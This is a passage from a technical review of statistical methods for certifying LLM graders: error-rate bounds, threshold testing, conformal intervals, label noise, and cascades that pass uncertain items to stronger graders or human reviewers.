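Five errors in 103 is an observed rate of 4.9%, about half the certified limit. The gap shrinks as the sample grows, and with 1,000 accepted verdicts an observed rate of about 8% is low enough to certify the same limit. These counts exclude withheld items. If a threshold accepts 40% of verdicts, getting 29 accepted ones requires about 73 labels.

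### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

The bound holds for a single threshold chosen before anyone looks at the labels. An operator who tests 100 thresholds has 100 chances to certify a bad one. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of tests. For 100 thresholds, each test must reach 99.95% confidence, which takes 73 verdicts without an error instead of 29.

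Fixed-sequence testing avoids this cost:

1. List the thresholds from strictest to laxest before looking at the labels.
2. Compute the upper bound for the first one at the full 95% confidence.
3. If the bound is within the limit, move on to the next threshold. Otherwise stop.
4. Use the last threshold that passed.

The procedure can end on a threshold that breaks the limit only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test. This happens at most 5% of the time, so the later tests need no correction.

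Here is an invented run with 300 labelled verdicts and a limit of 10%.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 7.2% | pass |
| 0.95 | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 7.7% | pass |
| 0.90 | 130 | 6 | 4.6% | 8.9% | pass |
| 0.85 | 170 | 12 | 7.1% | 11.2% | stop |
| 0.80 | 220 | 22 | 10.0% | – | not tested |

The procedure chooses 0.90 and accepts 43% of verdicts. Simple tuning would have chosen 0.80 and accepted 73%, with no margin at all.

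The first threshold on the list should not be too strict. If it accepts only ten verdicts, the upper bound on the error rate is 26% even when all ten are right, and the procedure stops without certifying any threshold. Counting the verdicts each threshold accepts requires only the confidence scores, so the operator can choose a suitable first threshold without looking at the labels.

### Agreement with a human majority

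Jung and colleagues combined these two tools to guarantee agreement with the majority of human annotators. Their confidence signal came from simulated annotators, and their system passed uncertain items along a chain of three graders. Each grader had its own threshold, tested with a third of the total $\delta$. The system's error rate is a weighted average of the three graders' error rates, so it can exceed the limit only if at least one grader's rate does. The chance of that is at most $\delta$, which Jung and colleagues set at 10%.

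They used 500 labelled comparisons to set the thresholds (392 for Auto-J). The table compares the system with the tuned threshold for GPT-4-turbo alone.

| Data and target agreement | Tuned: coverage | Tuned: met target | Guaranteed: coverage | Guaranteed: met target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | 57.7% | 47.5% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| ChatArena, 85% | 60.9% | 54.4% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J, 80% | 42.9% | 56.5% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

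The guarantee appears to barely reduce coverage, but the two systems also use different graders, so the table does not isolate the effect of the testing procedure.

The reported average agreement is also hard to reconcile with the method. On ChatArena it was 85.8%, just above the 85% target. At 63% coverage, the labelled sample has about 316 accepted items. Even if one grader had judged all of them, certifying an error rate of at most 15% with 90% confidence would require an observed error rate of about 12%, so average agreement should have been nearer 88%. The paper does not explain the difference.

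### A guarantee on average

SCOPE, by Badshah and colleagues, aims for a weaker guarantee in exchange for more coverage. It uses the entropy of the grader's average preference over both answer orders as its signal. For a risk limit $\alpha$, each accepted right verdict in the labelled sample contributes $-\alpha$ to a running total, and each accepted wrong one contributes $1-\alpha$. SCOPE uses the laxest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower. With $n$ accepted verdicts and $k$ errors, that condition is

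$$k + 1 \le \alpha n.$$

At a limit of 10%, 100 accepted verdicts may therefore include nine errors. Clopper–Pearson at 95% confidence would allow only four.

The SCOPE paper tested its method on 2,000 human-labelled pairs from each of three collections, using half to set the threshold and half to test it, over 1,000 random splits. With a 10% error limit, the average error rate among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% in all twelve combinations, but coverage varied much more.

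| Grader | MT-Bench: errors without abstention / coverage | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% / 24.6% | 24.3% / 59.4% | 24.9% / 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.8% / 50.4% | 15.0% / 89.2% | 22.1% / 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.7% / 50.2% | 12.0% / 98.3% | 21.9% / 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.5% / 54.3% | 13.4% / 93.5% | 19.8% / 58.3% |

Badshah and colleagues report that SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a tuned threshold (24.6% against 10.2% for Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench). The tuned baseline used a different signal, token probability from one answer order, and that difference must explain the gain. With the same signal, simple tuning would accept at least as many verdicts as SCOPE, because it requires only $k \le \alpha n$.

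The average is so close to the limit that many individual splits probably exceeded it. An operator sets a threshold once, from one labelled sample, and so may prefer a guarantee about that threshold to one about the average over all possible samples.

The proof of the average guarantee also has a gap. SCOPE adapts conformal risk control, which bounds the average loss on a new item if that item is exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos et al., 2024) covers losses that never rise as the rule becomes stricter. SCOPE's total loss can rise, because a stricter threshold may remove correct verdicts that were offsetting errors. The proof still assumes that the new item is exchangeable with the labelled ones after the threshold has been fitted to their labels.

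This matters, for example, if a grader is wrong on 20% of items however confident it is, which makes its confidence useless as a signal. In about 11% of labelled samples ($0.8^{10}$), its ten most confident verdicts are all correct, so the total reaches −1 and SCOPE accepts some verdicts. On new items, 20% of the accepted verdicts are wrong. Samples that lead SCOPE to accept nothing add no correct verdicts to offset these errors, so the error rate across all accepted verdicts is 20%, twice the limit.

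Clopper–Pearson with fixed-sequence testing could also certify this grader by luck, but its guarantee allows for this up to 5% of the time, so it still holds. The evidence for SCOPE is therefore experimental, and comes from tests with 1,000 labels per threshold and a signal that ranked verdicts fairly well. With few labels or a weak signal, the older Clopper–Pearson method is safer.

### Web search and a second threshold

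*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to graders that check short factual answers without a reference. Its signal is the entropy of the true/false verdict token. The grader works in up to three steps:

1. It judges the answer from memory, and the system accepts the verdict if the entropy is at most $t_1$.
2. Otherwise the system searches the web with the original question and adds the top three results to the prompt. The grader judges again, and the system accepts the new verdict if its entropy is at most $t_2$.
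3. If the entropy is still too high, the system abstains.

The method sets the thresholds by running both modes on every labelled item and searching for the pair $(t_1, t_2)$ that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the upper bound on the error rate within the limit. The experiments used 2,000 questions from each of four collections, with answers from two models, four graders and 100 random splits. The average error rate stayed at or below the limit in every configuration. The results below are for Qwen3-8B grading its own answers with a limit of 20%.

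| Question set | Errors from memory | Errors with search for every item | Coverage, memory only | Coverage, both modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 29% | 16% | 59% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 46% | 21% | 7% | 82% |
| PopQA | 56% | 12% | 3% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 42% | 24% | 5% | 74% |

On TriviaQA and PopQA, a grader that always searched and never abstained would have met the limit. The thresholds matter more on the other two datasets, although they can also avoid searches when the first verdict has high confidence.

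A control experiment suggests that the search results explain only part of the increase in coverage. On HotpotQA, the second prompt with its evidence section left empty raised coverage from 5% to 57%, compared with 74% when the evidence was included. The paper's discussion puts every control without retrieval at 7% or less, but its table contradicts this. The second prompt's wording may itself have made the grader's entropy more informative.

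Search results change over time, which violates an assumption of the proof. When the authors repeated the searches about three months later, most of the top three pages had changed in rank or address. The old thresholds still kept the average error rate within the limit on both sets tested, and coverage changed by at most 6 percentage points.

### The cost of searching many pairs

The proof in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the system picks its pair by searching the labelled data. The paper therefore also reports a Bonferroni-corrected version, whose guarantee covers the chosen pair. With 1,000 labelled items, each threshold can take up to 1,000 values, giving up to a million pairs. Correcting for a million tests raises the number of error-free verdicts needed to certify an error rate of at most 10% from 29 to 160.

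The next table shows what this does to the coverage of Qwen3-8B, without and with the correction.

| Question set | 10% limit | 15% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63% / 1% | 91% / 64% | 100% / 93% |
| Natural Questions | 2% / 0% | 24% / 0% | 82% / 5% |
| PopQA | 87% / 0% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 100% |
| HotpotQA | 4% / 0% | 49% / 0% | 74% / 30% |

At a 10% limit, the corrected version accepts almost nothing anywhere. The authors argue that the correction is far too strict, because neighbouring pairs accept nearly the same items and their tests are far from independent. They expect that a valid method could reach coverage much closer to the uncorrected figures, and they use the uncorrected version for their main results.

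They are probably right that the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary, but their experiments do not show that the guarantee still holds with 95% confidence without it. They report average error rates over the splits, while the guarantee concerns the share of splits whose error rate exceeds the limit. At a 20% limit, the average error rate on the harder sets was 18%. If the standard deviation was 2 points, the upper end of the range they give, roughly one split in six would exceed 20%. Some of that spread comes from the finite test sets, so the true failure rate could be lower.

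An operator can avoid most of the problem by splitting the labels in half, using one half to find a promising pair and the other to test only that pair at the full 95% confidence. The test needs no correction because the second half played no part in choosing the pair. The paper does not use this method, which would leave fewer labels for each step, but 500 labels are usually plenty to test one pair.

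### Intervals for numerical scores

The methods so far need verdicts that are either right or wrong. For graders that give scores, *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses split conformal prediction to build an interval around each score that should contain the human score. The simplest form works as follows:

1. For each of $n$ labelled items, compute the gap between the grader's score and the human score.
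2. Sort the gaps and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest.
3. Add and subtract that gap from each new score.

With 99 labelled essays and $\alpha$ = 0.10, the cutoff is the 90th smallest gap between the grader's score and the label. If that gap is 1.5 points, a new score of 7 gets the interval from 5.5 to 8.5. The new essay's gap is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so the interval contains the essay's label at least 90% of the time. The method requires no retraining of the grader and no assumption about how its errors are distributed.

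Every interval in this version has the same width, so the width can't help in choosing which items to withhold. To make it vary, one can divide each gap by the standard deviation of the grader's score probabilities before sorting, then multiply the ratio selected from the sorted list by a new item's standard deviation. Essays P and Q in the earlier example had expected scores of 3.83 and 3.10 on a five-point scale, with standard deviations of 0.96 and 1.87. If the selected ratio is 1.2, P's interval runs from 2.7 to 5.0, while Q's goes past both ends of the scale. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* treats the width of the interval as the grader's uncertainty, and *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends interval evaluation to several graders.

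In the conformal literature, the guarantee is called "coverage", which here means the share of intervals that contain the human score. The guarantee is an average over all items, so it can fail for those with narrow intervals. If half the intervals are narrow and contain the human score 84% of the time, and the other half are wide and contain it 96% of the time, the average is the guaranteed 90%, but an operator who accepts only the items with narrow intervals gets 84% coverage. To get a guarantee for the accepted scores themselves, the operator can count a score as correct if it is within, say, one point of the human score, and then apply the Clopper–Pearson procedure.

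### What an error limit leaves open

A guarantee on selective risk covers the accepted verdicts as a whole. Suppose 90% of accepted verdicts are on short answers, with 3% of them wrong, and the other 10% are on long proofs, with 60% of them wrong. The overall error rate is 8.7%, which meets a 10% limit despite the high error rate on proofs. A separate limit for proofs would need its own threshold and at least 29 labelled proofs with accepted verdicts.

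The guarantee also applies only when new items come from the same source as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a moderate departure from this by setting thresholds on some chatbots' answers and applying them to other chatbots' answers, with both groups' questions coming from the same platform. The system still met its target in more than 90% of runs, though at 85% agreement its coverage was 55%, down from 63% in the main experiment. New labels are needed if the subject, grader or prompt changes.

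A threshold on a weak signal can meet any error limit by accepting almost no verdicts. With a 5% limit, Qwen3-8B in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* accepted 12% of verdicts on TriviaQA and none on the other three sets, even with web search. More labels increase coverage up to a point. At a 10% limit on TriviaQA, coverage was 38% with 200 labels, 63% with 1,000 and 66% with 1,500. If the error rate stays above the limit even among the most confident verdicts, no number of labels will help.

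Improving the signal can raise coverage far more. A small add-on to the grader (a LoRA adapter) can be fine-tuned to predict whether the grader's verdicts are right. On HotpotQA, with a 10% error limit, this raised coverage from 4% to 44% with the same number of labels.

### Labelled items that come in groups

The binomial calculation assumes that labelled items are independent. Tests of AI agents often violate that assumption, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) give an example with 512 attempts at 32 web tasks, 16 per task, where outcomes within a task had a correlation of 0.80. By the earlier formula for correlated graders, the 16 attempts at a task count as about 1.2 independent attempts, so all 512 carry about as much information as 39 independent attempts.

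On these data, a Clopper–Pearson threshold with a 20% limit accepted 98% of verdicts. When the authors drew new sets of 32 tasks from the same data, the error rate exceeded 20% in 17.5% of the sets, compared with the promised 5%. This test is stricter than the guarantee requires, because the error rate in 32 tasks can exceed 20% by chance even if the long-run rate does not. The authors could not make the ordinary bound fail in simulations with a known long-run rate.

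An alternative, TaskBoot, resamples whole tasks many times and recomputes the error rate for each candidate threshold. It accepts a threshold if nearly all of these error rates are within the limit. In simulations, its guarantee failed in at most 1% of trials. With a 10% error limit, it let a specially trained grader with 4 billion parameters automatically reject 30% of tool-use attempts and 59% of web attempts. Stricter methods that account for grouping could not certify any threshold on the same data.

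As published, TaskBoot can pass a threshold based on too few verdicts. If a strict threshold accepts six verdicts and all are right, every redrawn sample also has an error rate of zero, so the threshold passes, even though the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate is 39%. Requiring a minimum number of accepted tasks would be sensible.

### Errors in the labels

All of these guarantees bound disagreement with the calibration labels, however those labels were produced. The main experiments in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* used labels from another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared each answer with a reference. When exact text matching was used instead, coverage for Qwen3-14B on Natural Questions fell from 56% to zero at a 15% error limit. The error rate stayed within the limit under both kinds of label, but each experiment measured errors with the same kind of label it had used to set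 the threshold.

In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) measured how much such labels can mislead. Two models answered factual questions and stated their confidence. The researchers used exact matching to label the answers correct or wrong, fitted several methods of rescaling the confidence to those labels, and kept the methods with the best Brier scores. People then labelled the held-out answers, judging 115 correct and 26 wrong. Exact matching had rejected 48 of the correct answers, often because of a paraphrase, and all 26 of the wrong ones.

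The chosen scales improved the Brier score by 0.239 over the raw confidence when measured against the exact-match labels, but worsened it by 0.103 when measured against the human labels. At an acceptance threshold of 0.8, they accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 than the raw confidence did and excluded only 8 more wrong ones.

A short identity explains the reversal. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the confidences that two scales give to answer $i$, $\ell_i$ its label and $z_i$ its true correctness. Write $\Delta$ for the Brier score of the first scale minus that of the second, so that a negative value favours the first. Then

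$$\Delta_{\text{label}} - \Delta_{\text{true}} = -\frac{2}{n}\sum_i (a_i-b_i)(\ell_i-z_i).$$

One correct answer had a rescaled confidence of 0.72 and a raw confidence of 1.00, but exact matching marked it wrong. The product for that answer is −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56, which biases the comparison towards the lower confidence. Every correct answer marked wrong biases it in the same direction, so the errors add up instead of cancelling.

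The effect was smaller when Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 255 new questions. The chosen scale was 0.017 worse when judged by human labels, and the confidence interval included zero. The study also concerns models' confidence in their own answers, though an operator could easily use the same exact-match labels to set a grader's threshold.

Labels that wrongly count good verdicts as errors mainly reduce coverage unnecessarily, but labels that share the grader's mistakes are more dangerous because they hide real errors. Suppose a grader is wrong on 120 of 1,000 accepted verdicts, and the model that supplies the labels makes the same mistake on 60 of them. If its other labels are right, the measured error rate is 6%, low enough to certify a 10% limit, while the true rate is 12%. Collecting more labels from the same model would tighten the bound but would not remove this bias.

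Giving the labelling model a reference answer makes shared mistakes less likely if the reference is correct and complete. Even the two human annotators in Feng and colleagues' study disagreed on 44 of 400 answers before a third resolved the disagreements, so a guaranteed error rate of 1% would mean little on a task like that.

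## Passing uncertain items to a stronger grader

An operator who withholds a verdict still has to do something with the item. People are expensive, so the item can go to a stronger grader first. In a two-stage cascade, a cheap grader judges every item, and its verdict stands if its confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise a more expensive grader judges the item from scratch, and its verdict replaces the first one. (The web search and the chain of three graders in the previous section work on the same principle.)

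### Cost and accuracy

Let $c_1$ be the first grader's fee per item, $e$ the share of items that the cascade escalates, and $c_2$ the second grader's average fee on those items. The expected cost per item is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

If the first grader costs 1 cent per item, the second costs 20 cents, and 30% of items are escalated, the average cost is 7 cents per item, compared with 20 cents if the second grader judged everything. The saving shrinks if the escalated items are longer or harder than the rest. If the second grader costs 30 cents for each of them, the average rises to 10 cents. An expensive first grader can eliminate the saving, because the operator pays for it on every item, including the escalated ones.

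For accuracy, write $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the two graders' accuracies, with "esc" for the escalated items and "acc" for the accepted ones. The cascade's accuracy $A$ differs from that of each grader working alone by

$$A - A_1 = e\,(a_2^{\text{esc}} - a_1^{\text{esc}}), \qquad A - A_2 = (1-e)\,(a_1^{\text{acc}} - a_2^{\text{acc}}).$$

The cascade improves on the first grader only if the second is right more often on the items where the first is unsure. It matches or beats the second grader only if the first is at least as accurate as the second on the items it keeps. A second grader that is better overall may still fail to help if its advantage is on items that the first grader confidently gets wrong.

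### A cheap grader that writes no text

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade that starts with Jev, TypeSafe's commercial decision model, which also appeared in the research on shared confident errors. Jev's confidence here is the largest probability it gives to any label.

They compared it with fourteen LLM graders and two reward models (models trained to score answers the way people would) on up to 5,172 judgments. The LLM graders also returned a verdict and a probability for each label, without an explanation. Most of the reasoning models ran at low effort. The main comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive grader in the study.

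| Task | Jev | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,500 preference pairs | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| HaluEval, 3,000 answers checked against evidence | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| 150 final answers checked against a reference | 94.0% | 96.7% |
| JudgeBench, 350 pairs with one objectively correct answer | 78.6% | 93.1% |

Jev charged about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 about 12 dollars. The median response times were 0.15 and 1.89 seconds.

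Jev did well where a grader can judge directly from the text, as with chat quality or an answer printed next to its evidence. It fell behind GPT-6 where the grader has to work something out, by 7 percentage points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles.

Wrong benchmark labels could have distorted these gaps, so a member of the research team relabeled 183 items without seeing the original labels or the graders' verdicts. These were all the items that Jev or GPT-6 had got wrong in a subset of 990, plus 20 controls. Of the 69 JudgeBench pairs on which exactly one grader had matched the original label, the person agreed with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one, so that gap is real. On a subset of 400 RewardBench pairs, the new labels widened GPT-6's lead from 1.3 to 3.0 points. On HaluEval, they contradicted the original labels on 24 of the 26 items that both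 graders had supposedly got wrong.

The protocol called for a human to do the second pass, but Claude Fable 5.1 did it instead. One of the paper's authors settled the 39 items on which the two passes differed.

### A threshold fixed in advance

Before looking at the test results, Li and colleagues wrote down their rule for choosing a threshold, which was to take the most lenient one that kept the cascade's accuracy within two points of the second grader's on 96 pilot pairs. With GPT-6 as the second grader, this gave a threshold of 0.9. They then applied that threshold to 1,610 other pairs, averaging Jev's probabilities over both answer orders.

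| Held-out pairs | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% |

Overall, the cascade beat GPT-6 by 0.9 points (95% interval 0.2 to 1.7). The escalated pairs included 85% of Jev's errors.

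The cascade escalated 31% of the pairs but cost 41% as much as judging every pair with GPT-6. Jev's two calls per pair add only about one percentage point. Most of the difference arises because the cascade escalates most often on JudgeBench, where inputs are longer and judging costs more. The reported shares imply that a JudgeBench pair costs almost three times as much to judge with GPT-6 as a RewardBench pair, so JudgeBench makes up 17% of the pairs but about 37% of the cost of judging them all with GPT-6.

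The paper's acknowledgements list API credits from OpenAI, which sells GPT-6, and funding from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a Carnegie Mellon research centre. They list no support from TypeSafe.

The 0.9-point lead over GPT-6 comes entirely from RewardBench and depends on that benchmark's labels. The person who rejudged disputed RewardBench pairs agreed with GPT-6 more often than the labels did, so label errors may account for some of the lead. The labels don't affect the cost saving.

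GPT-6 may also be the wrong baseline for comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol costs about half as much and was right on 93.0% of the same held-out pairs by itself, so switching to it would have achieved much of the saving without a cascade. A cascade from Jev to GPT-5.6 looked better still. On the study's 4,850 public judgments, it reached 91.2% accuracy at 17% of GPT-6's fee, compared with 90.0% for GPT-6.

That result used a threshold of 0.9, which was chosen from the same items it was scored on. The pilot rule instead set the threshold for GPT-5.6 at 0.7, and the cascade scored 4.8 points lower than GPT-5.6 on the JudgeBench pairs. The pilot had only 32 JudgeBench pairs, too few to reveal the problem.

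### Where Jev's confidence was useful

Jev's confidence was at least 0.9 on 3,744 of the 4,850 public judgments. On these, Jev was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%. On the other 1,106, Jev was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 75.0%. By the formulas above, escalating judgments with confidence below 0.9 gains 0.23 × 7.3 = 1.7 points of accuracy over using Jev alone and 0.77 × 0.3 = 0.2 points over using GPT-6 alone. Spending the same money to escalate randomly chosen judgments would have given 89.0% accuracy instead of 90.2%.

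Jev was also rarely confident in verdicts that depended on the order of the answers. Swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, and its original confidence was 0.9 or more on only three of those. When swapping changed Gemini 3 Flash's verdict, its confidence was above 0.9 in 64% of cases.

The choice of first grader affects both the cascade's accuracy and its cost. In a later comparison with GPT-6 as the second grader, the cascade starting with GPT-4.1 mini stayed within a point of GPT-6's accuracy on JudgeBench but cost 98% as much as GPT-6 alone, because few of GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts reached the threshold. The cascade starting with Gemini 3 Flash accepted 80% of that model's JudgeBench verdicts and lost 4.4 points of accuracy.

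Jev now has alternatives. Li and colleagues also ran 21 open-weight decision models on the same judgments, and six had accuracies within sampling error of Jev's. Several ranked their errors at least as well as Jev did, but nobody has yet tested them in this cascade.

### Where it failed

RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one and varies how elaborately each is written. When the two answers had the same style, Jev's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.84. When the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, the AUROC fell to 0.76, and the error rate among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 rose from 3.0% to 7.9%.

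A cascade with a threshold of 0.9 was one point less accurate than GPT-6 on these harder pairs. Matching GPT-6 required a threshold of 0.99, which escalated 76% of the pairs.

The method failed on prose with no reference to check against. Li and colleagues gave three graders 200 general responses, half of which humans had labelled as containing hallucinations. Jev was right on 53.5%, GPT-4.1 mini on 54.0% and GPT-5.4 on 56.0%, all close to chance. Their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96, and Jev's AUROC was 0.50, so no confidence threshold could help. Escalating from Jev to either of the other graders would have replaced one near-random verdict with another.

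A cascade also cannot correct errors that both graders make. Jev gave 2,332 of the public judgments a confidence of 1.0, and on all but two of these, Jev and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong. About 50 of the 2,332 were wrong according to the benchmark labels, though some of those labels are mistaken. Accepting Jev's verdicts on these items loses almost no accuracy relative to using GPT-6, but the shared errors remain.

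Rao and Callison-Burch got less favourable results with Jev on rubric grading. On seven datasets, their cascades cost less than half as much as the best LLM grader, and as little as 6% as much on the chemistry answers of RiceChem, but added little or no accuracy. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot answers, the best cascade into a more expensive grader beat every grader in that price tier by at least 3.7 points, but a cheaper Gemini model used alone beat the cascade by 1.4 points.

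### A live test on harder pairs

The results so far come mostly from combining verdicts that the researchers had already collected. Li and colleagues also ran the cascade live on two new sets of pairs, using a protocol they fixed before the first call. One set came from PPE, which also supplied the training pairs for the linear probe described earlier. The other came from a part of JudgeBench with answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose sets on which Jev is weak to test whether the procedure would escalate enough.

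For each set, they used 100 labelled pairs to choose a threshold, this time with a stricter rule that allows for chance. The rule gave thresholds of 0.95 for PPE and 0.99 for JudgeBench. On the remaining 570 pairs, Jev alone was right on 76.1%, while GPT-6 alone and the cascade were each right on 90.2%. The cascade escalated 74% of the pairs, including 93% of Jev's errors, and cost 75.5% as much as GPT-6 alone.

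The cascade's exact match with GPT-6 on PPE is partly luck. It judged two more pairs correctly than GPT-6 on general knowledge, and one fewer each on mathematics and formatting instructions. The 95% interval for the overall difference runs from −0.7 to 0.7 points, which is still a good result given that the cascade's first grader trails GPT-6 by 14 points.

It saved hardly any time, though, because an escalated pair has to wait for both graders. The median was 1.87 seconds per pair, compared with 1.91 for GPT-6 alone. In an earlier live run with 47% of pairs escalated, the median fell from 2.10 seconds to 0.27.

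### Routing uncertain reward-model comparisons

A cascade can also supply the training signal for a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores the language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model is fast but unreliable on answers unlike those it learned from. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send the reward model's uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

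Their reward model reads a prompt with two answers and estimates how much better the first is. Its final layer is a Gaussian process, which also measures how far the pair is from the training data. If $h$ is the hidden state for the pair and $g(h)$ the raw preference, then

$$u = \sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi(h)^\top \Sigma\,\phi(h)}, \qquad p = \frac{g(h)}{u}.$$

Here $\phi$ is a fixed random transformation, $\lambda$ is a scaling constant, and $\Sigma$ is a matrix, computed from the training pairs, that makes the product small for familiar inputs. The uncertainty $u$ is therefore close to 1 for pairs like the training data and grows with distance from that data. Unfamiliar pairs also get a weaker preference $p$.

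The routing rule uses $p$ for training when $u$ is at or below a threshold. When $u$ is above the threshold, DeepSeek-R1 picks the better answer or declares a tie, and the system converts a preference into a large fixed difference and a tie into zero. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt, and each answer's training signal is its average difference from the other three. For example, differences of 2, 1 and −0.5 give a signal of 0.83.

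Jev's confidence is low both for unfamiliar pairs and for close ones. Xu and colleagues try to isolate unfamiliarity, the epistemic part of the uncertainty. They argue that a stronger grader can help with unfamiliar pairs but not with pairs on which people disagree. Their main experiments compare routing by $u$ only with random routing, so they do not show that $u$ works better than the reward model's own preference probability.

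The next table shows accuracy when the pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 were chosen by uncertainty and when the same number were chosen at random. The reward model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 6,766 preference pairs.

| Test set | Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Selected by uncertainty | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
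| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

The reward model alone scored 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.3% and 88.1%. On RM-Bench, the cascade sent 44% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 and gained 14 points over the reward model alone. Sending 44% at random gained 9 points, because DeepSeek-R1 was so much better, and the uncertainty signal added the other 5. The cascade still scored 6 points below DeepSeek-R1, which means that many of the reward model's errors must have been on pairs that it kept.

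Uncertain pairs also took longer to judge. When 24% of RewardBench pairs were routed by uncertainty, the evaluation took 540 seconds, compared with 361 seconds when the same number were routed at random. This makes $c_2$ in the cost formula higher than the second grader's usual average.

The effect on training was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts with LLM grading, the trained model's win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone and 29.8% when uncertainty routing sent 18% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1. Random routing of a similar share gave 28.5%. Uncertainty routing beat random routing at all three thresholds on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

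But routing a random 6% of the comparisons to the stronger grader lowered the Arena-Hard win rate to 26.5%, even though that grader is more accurate. This suggests that chance differences between training runs may be as large as the benefit.

### Checking whether a cascade pays

A cascade is worth building if the second grader is clearly better on the items where the first is unsure, the first is about as good on the items it keeps, and no cheaper grader matches the result alone. The fees limit how much it can escalate. If the escalated items cost about the same as the others, the cascade saves money only while

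$$e < 1 - \frac{c_1}{c_2}.$$

A first grader that costs 60% as much as the second has to settle at least 60% of the items to break even, but one as cheap as Jev has to settle only a small share.

An operator can check all of this on about 100 items, using the stricter rule from the live test:

1. Draw the items at random from the actual workload, have people label them, and run both graders on all of them. If the second grader is no better than the first, or both are near chance, a cascade won't help.
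2. List some candidate thresholds. For each one, work out the verdict the cascade would have given on every item, and set $d_i$ to 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the second grader is right, and 0 otherwise.
3. Compute the mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s_d$ of these values, and keep the threshold if $\bar d - 1.645\,s_d/\sqrt{n} \ge -0.02$. This allows a loss of two points with a margin for chance.
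4. Of the thresholds that pass, take the laxest. If none passes, send every item to the second grader.
5. Add up the fees actually charged at that threshold, and compare the cascade with random escalation and with any cheaper single grader.
6. Test the chosen threshold on new labelled items from the same workload.

In the live test's PPE sample, grading with a threshold of 0.9 got two of the 100 pairs wrong that GPT-6 got right, and none right that GPT-6 got wrong. The mean difference was exactly −2 points, but the lower bound was −4.3, so the rule excluded 0.9 and selected 0.95, which got no pairs wrong that GPT-6 got right.

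Li and colleagues tested the margin by repeatedly drawing 96 labelled pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench and choosing a threshold from each draw. Without the margin, the cascade lost more than two points on the remaining pairs in 44% of draws. This happened in 5% of draws with the margin and in 0.6% with separate thresholds for the two benchmarks. All the draws came from the same pool, so the cascade would do worse on a real workload that changes over time.

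The rule is too optimistic when the sample contains no losses. The standard deviation can then be zero, which makes the lower bound zero too and leaves no margin for uncertainty. Yet a cascade that loses 2.9% of items to the second grader would show no losses in 100 items about 5% of the time. Ruling out a loss of two points with 95% confidence requires 149 items without a loss, by the same calculation as for the error-free verdicts in the previous section.

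Running both graders on unlabelled items provides a further check without more human work. The cascade's accuracy can differ from the second grader's only on accepted items where the two graders disagree. If 1,000 items include 10 such disagreements, the two accuracies on those items differ by at most one percentage point, whatever the correct labels are.

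## Spending human labels on flagged items

If no stronger grader can settle the flagged items, they go to people, who rarely have time for all of them. A human label can correct the verdict on one item or help estimate a system's overall score, and these two uses require labels on different items.

### Disagreement and ignorance

An obvious approach is to review the most uncertain items first, measuring uncertainty by the entropy of the grader's predicted distribution of human labels. An item can rank high either because competent raters would disagree about it or because they would agree but the grader can't predict their answer.

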